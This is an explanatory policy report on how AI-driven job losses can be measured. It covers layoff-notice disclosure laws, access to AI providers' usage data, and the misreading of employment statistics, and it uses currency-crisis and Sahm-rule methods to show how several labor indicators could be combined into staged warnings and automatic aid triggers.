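The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State's form for these notices has directly asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that tick the box must then name the technology.

According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box. In December 2026, Giella still reported that no notice had cited AI.

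Either AI contributed to almost none of these layoffs, or some employers did not disclose its role. The Census Bureau's survey, which firms answer in confidence, allows a rough check. About 2.5 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, half of the 5 percent that reported any effect. If the 160 companies were typical, about four of them should have ticked the box, and the chance that none would is 0.975¹⁶⁰, or about 2 percent. This calculation is only suggestive, because companies that announce mass layoffs are not typical and small firms dominate the Census survey. But the box also covers automation of every kind, including warehouse machinery and ordinary software, which makes a true zero harder to believe.

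Employers may have left the box blank without intending to deceive anyone. The state added the question to the form but did not change the law behind it. National Law Review notes that employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." An employer in doubt gains nothing by ticking the box and risks bad publicity.

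### Disclosure laws and the incentives they create

California's new law asks for much more detail. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor approved on September 30, 2026. It applies when an employer gives notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure that AI or other automation caused "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs. The employer then has to report:

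- the number, occupation and location of the layoffs
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the type of AI or other technology

The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella.

The list of job functions could be useful for an early-warning system, because researchers could compare the tasks employers say they automated with those that exposure scores rank highest. But employers still decide whether AI was a substantial cause. If they decide it was, they must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice, which gives them a reason to decide otherwise. An employer can also stay below the threshold of 50 layoffs within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees by dismissing people in smaller groups.

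The final law also leaves out hiring, where AI's effect has been clearest so far. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, or face fines of up to $500 a day. The legislature replaced this with a study of how AI affects hiring, due by January 2028. An employer that stops recruiting junior claims adjusters but dismisses nobody therefore does not have to report it.

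Other states have chosen different designs. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring firms with more than 50 employees to report yearly on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

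Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the federal proposal, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, in November 2025. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, companies and federal agencies would tell the Secretary of Labor how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due to" AI, and how many they had hired or retrained because of it. The rules would have to consider a company's size, revenue and industry, and protect confidential information (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025).

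House members introduced their own version in June 2026. A draft from Representative Horsford's office (2026) would require employers to add industry codes to their reports and would let the Secretary add questions about AI to existing surveys. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from a research center on AI policy, lists as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Employers are also likely to answer less honestly the more a disclosure costs them, an instance of Goodhart's law. Another New York bill would require employers that displace workers through automation to keep them on the payroll or retrain them for 90 days, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations. That might protect workers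 well, but it would give employers a strong financial reason to name another cause. A law that both measures displacement and attaches obligations to it will probably measure it badly. Confidential survey questions, as in the House draft, avoid this problem because an honest answer costs the employer nothing.

### Who holds the usage data

AI companies have a different kind of influence, because they hold the records of what people use AI for. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (October 2026), Goodger and Wierzbicka draw on a Brussels workshop of economists, civil servants and campaigners to argue that current evidence on AI adoption rests on self-reports from individuals and businesses. Only AI providers can gather comprehensive records of actual use, and they benefit when people assume that AI at work is inevitable.

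The direction of any bias is hard to predict. A company that sells AI to employers gains from the belief that AI can do people's jobs, but loses if that belief leads to regulation or public anger. Goodger and Wierzbicka note that AI executives have retreated from their predictions of mass job loss while their companies hired well-known economists and published policy proposals. Anthropic's researchers, however, published results that undercut their chief executive's forecast.

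Even an honest company has to make choices that change the result. For example, Anthropic's observed exposure score counts every use through the API as automated. The invented claims adjuster scored 0.12 partly because customers checked insurance policies entirely through the API. Anthropic could reasonably count those uses as collaboration instead. The automation factor for that task would then fall from 1 to 0.5, and the adjuster's score would fall by about a fifth, to 0.095, with no change in how anyone works.

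Anthropic publishes its counts by task, and OpenAI publishes studies of how people use its products. Outside economists, including Yin and Ogut, have used this material critically. But outsiders can't read the conversations, so they can't check whether Anthropic's software assigned each one to the right task. They also can't match usage at a particular firm with that firm's hiring.

Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want a legal duty on AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to share certain data with researchers approved by regulators. The main objection is that conversations with AI contain personal and commercial secrets. A secure facility where researchers can run calculations without taking records away would reduce that risk, but make the work slower and more expensive.

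Senator Warner's milder proposal, the *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), would set up a federal framework for workforce data that covers AI providers but leaves participation optional. A voluntary system is easier to pass, but companies with embarrassing figures can stay out, so its averages could look better than reality.

Access would not fix records that users distort. *Human Resources Director* mentions Amazon employees who gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use. If employers reward heavy use, staff may run AI on work that doesn't need it, and a provider's logs will record that as adoption. Observed exposure could be sensitive to this because its usage threshold is low.

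### Political pressure on official statistics

Governments can also gain from a distorted picture, since one with weak job figures may prefer to blame AI instead of its own policies, or may want the figures to look better than they are.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers rigged, without giving evidence. Career staff produce the estimates and revise them every month. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, called the firing groundless. The next yearly benchmark also lowered the job count, which suggests that the monthly figures were too high. McEntarfer later co-wrote the SIEPR brief on AI and jobs.

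Nobody has shown that the firing changed any published number. But officials who fear for their jobs may delay bad news or avoid new measures that could produce it, which is a danger for an early-warning system. Governments can also quietly weaken statistics by not funding them, and it is then hard to tell whether they meant to apply pressure or save money.

Political interference distorted Argentina's inflation figures. In 2007 the government replaced staff responsible for the consumer price index, and for the next few years official inflation averaged about 8 percent a year. Economists who collected prices from supermarket websites found a rate of about 20 percent. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. Data from payroll and job-posting companies could reveal similar distortions in employment figures, as long as the companies keep publishing and researchers know how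 their data differ from the official figures.

### Accurate numbers, wrong conclusions

Most mistaken reports about AI and jobs don't require anyone to manipulate anything. The table gives four figures that are easy to misread.

| Figure | Mistaken conclusion | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations | Most of these jobs will disappear | AI could save time on most of the tasks |
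| 19% kept-pace gap for young workers | AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs | Young people's employment fell 11% in exposed occupations and grew 10% in the others |
| 142,393 cuts attributed to AI | AI eliminated 142,393 jobs this year | Employers announced plans to cut that many jobs and named AI as the reason |
| No clear change in total employment | AI has had no effect on jobs | Any effect is too small or too concentrated to detect in the total |

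Treating exposure as expected job loss is the oldest of these mistakes, and readers of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure made it more than a decade ago. Goodger and Wierzbicka report that several participants in the Brussels workshop complained about it, and they cite a critical review on SSRN, a site for working papers, that discusses how such figures get misrepresented. They describe a similar error with companies' AI budgets and performance targets, which commentators take at face value instead of checking them against actual use and gains. Spending can overstate use because a firm can buy AI licenses that few of its employees open.

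TechEquity read 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most often. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, 13 found the outcome unclear, and two found that new jobs would offset the losses. More than half of the first 13 used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, in some cases the same model being assessed. TechEquity concludes that the studies with the most rigorous methods are the least certain.

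The review is a useful check on headlines, but its counts are weak evidence about AI's effect. TechEquity chose the studies by how often the press cites them, so the split partly reflects what journalists find interesting. The review's first category also mixes measurements of what has happened with forecasts. TechEquity misdescribes the best-known exposure score as well, explaining exposure as whether AI could do a task as well as an expert. The Eloundou raters judged whether a worker with AI could do the task in half the time. A reader who takes TechEquity's definition literally would infer more about replacing people than the score supports.

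The claim that the studies can't separate AI from other reasons for layoffs is too sweeping for the research as a whole. Stanford economists using payroll data tested interest rates, remote work and education as alternative explanations to AI, though they could not settle how much of the employment gap each explains.

The opposite mistake is to treat a stable employment total as proof that AI is displacing no one. The headline in Human Resources Director reads "the labor data isn't buying it", but the economist it quotes, Elena Magrini of Lightcast, said only that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. That could be true even with a serious loss of entry-level jobs, because workers aged 22 to 25 are such a small share of the workforce.

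### Warnings that change what people do

A warning about the job market can also change the outcome it predicts, because workers, students and employers react to it. Americans have heard the warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac University polls that TechEquity cites, the share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

A warning can seem to come true because it scares people away from an occupation. Suppose 1,000 people work as paralegals, and 100 leave and 100 join each year. A widely reported warning persuades 40 of the next 100 entrants to study something else, although law firms still want as many paralegals as before. After a year there are 960 paralegals. The employment data show a 4 percent decline in a highly exposed occupation, so the warning looks correct.

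A law firm that reads that AI will soon draft contracts may stop recruiting trainees before testing the software. The demand for trainees would really have fallen, but because of the forecast rather than anything AI can do.

Pay helps to show whether workers are avoiding an occupation or employers need fewer of them. If workers avoid an occupation that employers still need to fill, starting pay should rise and vacancies should stay open longer. If employers need fewer workers, vacancies should fall and pay should stagnate. In the payroll data, young workers' starting pay has not risen noticeably with exposure. This is evidence against their avoidance of exposed jobs explaining most of the fall, but it is weak because supply and demand could have fallen together.

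Students are the most likely to overreact to a warning, because they choose a field years before they look for work in it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. Demand for radiologists has since grown. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would now have fewer new radiologists to hire, and software vendors could have pointed to the shortage as a reason to automate.

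A warning that helps workers can also be mistaken for a false alarm. Suppose AI is about to eliminate 100 jobs at insurers in one city, and a public warning leads 70 of the workers to retrain and change jobs in time, so only 30 claim unemployment benefits. An evaluator who judges the warning by the rise in claims may conclude that it was wrong, and the agency may then raise its threshold and miss the next case. It would be fairer to check whether the number of jobs in the occupation fell as predicted, and whether workers fared worse in similar cities that received no warning.

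## How can several indicators be combined into one warning?

Waiting until several indicators agree before acting limits the harm from any one that someone has gamed or that has moved for reasons unrelated to AI. Their agreement is weak evidence, however, if the same outside cause could have moved all of them. Someone also has to decide beforehand which readings call for which response, and most organizations that track AI and jobs have not done so.

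### What the existing trackers publish

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its dashboard of ADP payroll data every month. The version launched with data to April 2026 covered 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. The Lab presents the figures as an early signal, but cautions that they show a correlation between AI exposure and employment, not proof of a cause. In February 2026 the Stanford economists reported that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. An agency that raised an alarm about AI in 2023 would therefore have identified a real decline but probably misattributed it to AI.

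In March 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of unemployment among exposed and unexposed workers to establish a method before any large effects appeared. Setting the method early limits the temptation to pick the most striking comparison afterwards. Anthropic plans to repeat the analysis but has not committed to any response based on the result.

In June 2026, under an executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom, California launched the first state system that sorts unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure. State officials want it to guide job training and employment help, according to KALW (2026), a San Francisco radio station. Claimants choose their occupation from a list, and researchers assign it an exposure score. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) report that occupations with high exposure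 produced 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019. They found no statewide surge since ChatGPT's release.

Some groups looked different. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hyman and his colleagues think the 2023 jump probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find the later, smaller excess harder to explain without AI, but they can't attribute it to AI without data on which firms use AI.

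The United Kingdom created an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. Its tasks include advising on when the government should introduce new policies, according to *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026). In its June prospectus, the UK's AI Economics Institute (2026), run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department, promises government-wide dashboards and new links between public and private data, but leaves policy decisions to departments.

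The European Commission has promised an expert group on AI and the labor market, whose remit includes early-warning tools. The Brussels workshop that Goodger and Wierzbicka describe chose four priority indicators: junior job vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure due to AI, and the labor share of GDP (the part of national income that goes to workers). Goodger and Wierzbicka want a unit in the Commission's employment directorate to publish live dashboards. The four indicators would move at very different times. Vacancies can fall within months of a change in hiring plans, but the labor share reflects the whole economy and could take years to respond.

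| Source | What it offers | Threshold | Action tied to a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and ADP | Monthly employment by age and exposure | None | None |
| Anthropic's March 2026 study | Unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers | None | None |
| California's tracker | Monthly claims by exposure | None | None fixed in advance |
| UK institute | Planned dashboards | None | None |
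| EU plans | Four priority indicators | None | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal | No new data | National unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above past peaks | Yes, a set of policies for each level |

Only the proposal in the last row names numbers, and it uses the national unemployment rate instead of any task-based indicator.

### How economists set thresholds for currency crises

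Economists who wanted to predict currency crises in the 1990s also had many indicators and no reliable one. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, gave each indicator a threshold. A reading beyond it is a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They chose the thresholds by looking at past crises and counting how often each candidate threshold gave a correct signal or a false one. The standard summary is

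Noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm periods with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis periods with a signal

An indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 is useless because it fires as often in calm periods as before crises. Indicators with lower ratios are better.

The same method could set a threshold for job postings. Suppose an agency has 200 past yearly readings for different occupations, and employment fell steeply within two years after 10 of them.

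| Alarm when postings fall by | Declines caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 190 | Noise-to-signal ratio | Total cost if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 76 | 0.44 | 86 |
| 20% | 7 | 19 | 0.14 | 49 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 0.11 | 76 |

The 30 percent threshold has the lowest ratio but misses seven of the ten declines. Choosing by the ratio alone tends to favor alarms that rarely go off. The last column also takes into account how bad a miss is judged to be, and by that measure the 20 percent threshold is best. If a miss were only as bad as two false alarms, the 30 percent threshold would be best.

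*Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) then combined the indicators, using data on 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Almost no crisis followed a single bad shock, so the number of parts of an economy in trouble mattered. The best of four ways to combine the signals weighted each indicator by its track record. If each weight is one divided by the noise-to-signal ratio, an indicator with a ratio of 0.14 would count about seven times as much as a useless one with a ratio of 1.

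Kaminsky tested the system on the Asian crises of 1997, which were not in the sample, and found signs of distress as early as 18 months before the currencies collapsed. Edison, at the Federal Reserve, found in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that an extended version of the method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists two of those weaknesses, a high rate of false alarms and an inability to predict when a crisis would come.

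### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule, the best-known threshold in labor statistics, uses a single indicator. It gives a signal when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households in a recession. The rule is easy to check, and the unemployment rate, unlike payroll figures, changes little after publication.

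The Sahm rule signaled early in every US recession from 1970 to 2020, with very few false alarms. It signaled again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that immigration was enlarging the labor force, which can raise unemployment without widespread layoffs.

Anthropic's scenario of a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would add about 0.75 points to national unemployment. If that happened within a year, the increase would exceed the Sahm rule's half-point threshold. If it took three years, unemployment would rise by only a quarter of a point a year and would not trigger the rule. The rule would not show the cause in either case. A similar rule for the unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers would help with the cause, but Anthropic estimates that its method can detect only gaps of about 1 point or more, so noise would often trigger a half-point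 threshold.

### Why there is so little to calibrate on

Hyman and his colleagues had six layoffs on which to test California's tracker, far fewer than the 102 crises Kaminsky had to learn from. They looked for large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs, took the planned dates from the employers' legal notices, and counted unemployment claims by their former staff. The six employers' combined claims were about 100 a week beforehand and jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks.

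This is good evidence that claims data record a mass layoff quickly, but weak evidence that the tracker can identify AI as the cause. A software company that dismissed staff after losing a big customer would produce much the same spike. The researchers also had to rely partly on employers' explanations to decide which layoffs were due to AI.

Six events are also too few to establish a detection rate. An indicator that caught all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it had caught all 76 of Kaminsky's currency crises, the lower limit would be 96 percent.

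Older episodes of job loss are an imperfect basis for fitting a warning threshold, because economists still disagree about what caused them. In Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, Maxim Massenkoff points to the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s, whose effect on employment remains disputed.

Researchers can estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate by running it on data from years before generative AI, when any alarm about generative AI must be false. The "AI effect" that the Stanford economists found for 2018 in payroll data was one such false alarm. Researchers can also estimate an indicator's detection rate by adding an artificial decline to real data and counting how often the indicator detects it.

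There are few calm years to use, though. California's claims records start in January 2017, and the pandemic distorts March 2020 to January 2022, which leaves less than four years of ordinary months before ChatGPT. Stanford's dashboard covers firms with five years of continuous records and moves that window forward every month. If the design stays the same, November 2022 and the baseline for most of the published comparisons will drop out of the window in late 2027.

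Testing on old data cannot show how common AI displacement is about to be, so an agency has to assume a figure. How far it should trust an alarm depends heavily on that figure.

### Why most single alarms would be wrong

Suppose an agency watches 1,000 occupations, and AI is about to displace workers in 5 percent of them. Its indicator fires for 80 percent of those occupations and for 10 percent of the others.

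| | Displacement coming | No displacement coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The indicator is correct for 895 of the 1,000 occupations, yet only 40 of its 135 alarms are right, or 30 percent. Unaffected occupations are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real cases do. In general,

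Chance that an alarm is right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of occupations facing displacement), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a base rate of 1 percent, the chance falls to 7 percent, and with a base rate of 20 percent it rises to 67 percent. Cutting false alarms helps more than catching every case. A perfect detection rate would raise the 30 percent only to 34 percent, whereas reducing false alarms from 10 to 4 percent would raise it to 51 percent.

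Checking many groups at once makes false alarms more likely. California's tracker covers 14 regions and 20 industries. If each of these 34 groups independently had a 5 percent chance of crossing a threshold by luck, the chance that at least one would cross it would be more than 80 percent. The Bay Area result is more credible than that figure suggests, because the researchers had good reason to look there first. A similar rise in a randomly chosen region would call for a stricter threshold.

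### When two indicators agree

Suppose the agency has two indicators, each as accurate as the one above, and raises an alarm only when both fire. If their errors are unrelated, both fire for 32 of the 50 occupations that face displacement (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and for 9.5 of the other 950 (950 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 77 percent of the alarms are correct.

The improvement depends on the two indicators' false alarms being unrelated. If a single outside cause sets off both, as the shift to remote work could, they will often be wrong together. The table shows how fast the benefit disappears.

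| When one indicator gives a false alarm, chance that the other does too | False joint alarms | Joint alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 9.5 | 77% |
| 30% | 28.5 | 53% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 40% |
| 100% (errors always coincide) | 95 | 25% |

In the bottom row, requiring two indicators to agree is worse than using one, because the second removes eight real alarms and no false ones. Even in the best case, requiring agreement lowers the detection rate from 80 to 64 percent.

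Using data from different organizations protects against only some errors. The Census Bureau's hiring records can show whether ADP's customers are unusual, but they can't rule out remote work as an alternative explanation, because it would affect both sources and job postings too. The second indicator should therefore come from jobs where the alternative explanation doesn't apply. For remote work, these include bank tellers and file clerks.

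An agency also has to avoid requiring agreement between indicators that measure different things. Payroll records can show a fall in hiring, whereas unemployment claims measure layoffs. Hyman and his colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed jobs, but they point out that young workers often don't qualify for benefits or don't know about them. If AI displaces people mainly by reducing entry-level hiring, a rule that requires both payroll and claims data to move might never trigger a warning.

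### Watch, investigate, act

An agency can respond to uncertain alarms in stages, taking cheap measures first and others as its confidence grows. Each alarm multiplies the odds of displacement by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. With the 80 percent detection rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate used above, the multiplier is 8. From a base rate of 5 percent, one alarm raises the chance of displacement to 30 percent. If the indicators' errors are unrelated, a second alarm raises it to 77 percent and a third to 96 percent. If the second indicator gives no alarm, the chance falls to 9 percent.

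| Stage | What puts an occupation there | Chance of displacement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A high exposure score | 5% | Publish its figures every month |
| Investigate | One indicator crosses its threshold | 30% | Collect more data: larger survey samples, interviews with employers, checks for other causes |
| Act | A second indicator with unrelated errors confirms the first | 77% | Offer retraining places and warn colleges |
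| Act further | A third confirms, and workers are measurably worse off | 96% | Provide income support |

The percentages are only as accurate as the assumed rates, but the order of the responses does not depend on those rates. Extra data collection wastes little if the alarm is false. Retraining takes months or years, so it has to start before the evidence is complete, although a false alarm could lead people to leave a healthy occupation. Income support starts after people lose work, so it can wait for the strongest evidence.

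In late 2026, entry-level jobs in office occupations exposed to AI would belong in the second stage. Payroll and Census records both show a decline in these jobs, but the same non-AI causes could explain the decline in both.

Every stage needs a comparison group, such as workers of the same age in the same industry whose jobs are less exposed to AI. The agency should specify that group before the data come in, along with the exposure score, base month, threshold and conditions for ending an alert, so that officials can't later choose whichever versions suit them.

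Seasonal adjustment can determine whether claims data trigger a warning. For September 2026, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reported a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations. The unadjusted figures published beside that statement fell by 4.4 percent under one exposure measure and 9.1 percent under the other. A rule to issue an alert whenever claims rise would have triggered one on the adjusted data but not on the unadjusted data. In October, adjusted claims fell by 1.3 and 2.0 percent under the two measures. The Lab called all of these changes normal fluctuations, but it has not published a threshold for an abnormal change.

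The agency should also publish a log of its alarms, which could give the date, the reading and what happened to the occupation over the next two years. The log should include occupations that shrank without an alarm, because the detection rate can't be calculated from alarms alone. Over time, the agency could use the log to replace the assumed error rates with measured ones. Of 20 joint alarms, about 15 should be right if the two indicators' errors are unrelated, but only about 5 if they always coincide.

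### Should a threshold release money automatically?

Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits program has automatically lengthened unemployment insurance when unemployment in a state is high. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and notes that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests considering an automatic trigger that is uniform across states. A plan from the Office of Senator Bennet (2024) would also extend and expand benefits automatically.

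In a simulation study described by MIT News, the economist Jonathan Gruber and co-authors found that automatic triggers for extending unemployment benefits would cost about the same as the packages Congress eventually approved. The triggers would also give certainty to workers, who now often learn at the last minute, or after their benefits expire, whether Congress will extend them. But the simulations also showed a drawback of acting early, because triggers meant to fire at the very start of a recession would extend benefits in healthier labor markets, on average, than past extensions did.

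Anthropic's framework attaches policies to three levels of national unemployment.

| Unemployment rate | Main responses Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance against lower pay in a new job, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, and payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, and possibly new taxes and a universal basic income |

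These levels show how bad things have already become, so they are useful for deciding how much help to give but they warn late. Even the "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would raise US unemployment only to about 5 percent, which is still in the first row. Passing 10 percent would take something closer to Anthropic's most extreme example, in which every worker in the most exposed tenth loses their job and unemployment rises from 4 to 13 percent. Anthropic also supports rules to slow displacement at the second level, provided they apply to all firms, but as a company that sells AI, it has an interest in making that level hard to reach.

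Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before disruption is visible, without waiting for a trigger, because savings need years to grow. Its framework also recommends a small government unit to flag early signals. It lists further statistics to watch, including wages and labor force participation, but sets no thresholds for them.

OpenAI has proposed safety nets that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes preset thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. Such triggers would require distinguishing job losses caused by AI from other job losses, which economists can't yet do reliably. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced funding for 14 outside projects, two of which are directly relevant to triggers. A commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link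 indicators of disruption to sets of policies prepared in advance. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. Results are due in 2027.

Livelihood insurance would not require proof of why an individual lost a job, much as some crop insurance pays out when rainfall is low without anyone inspecting the field. But the payments would not always go to people who lost jobs. If the number of claims adjusters fell by a fifth, an adjuster who kept a well-paid job might receive money, while a worker laid off from a stable occupation would get nothing. The best official count of jobs by occupation also takes about 11 months to appear.

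The main objection to AI-specific aid comes from experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI's idea of extra help for "industry-specific displacement" because similarly restrictive eligibility rules kept workers from getting benefits under that program. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends repairing general unemployment insurance first, so that it can respond to any kind of shock. The labor-law blog OnLabor instead considers aid for trade displacement the minimum starting point for people who lose jobs to AI.

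The case for a general trigger is stronger for income support. A laid-off worker needs to pay rent whatever caused the layoff, and a trigger that ignores the cause still works when economists disagree about it. It also gives employers no reason to hide their use of AI. Indicators that try to isolate AI's effect are more useful when the cause matters, such as in deciding whether to train more people for an occupation. After an ordinary slump, the jobs would probably come back, so retraining people for other work could be a mistake.

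No trigger, however, can fix the gaps in unemployment insurance itself. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that the system is meant to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a lasting change in the economy. It also notes that most of the system's benefits exclude people who are new to the labor market, the group for whom the warning signs have been clearest. Extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would not help a graduate who doesn't qualify for them.
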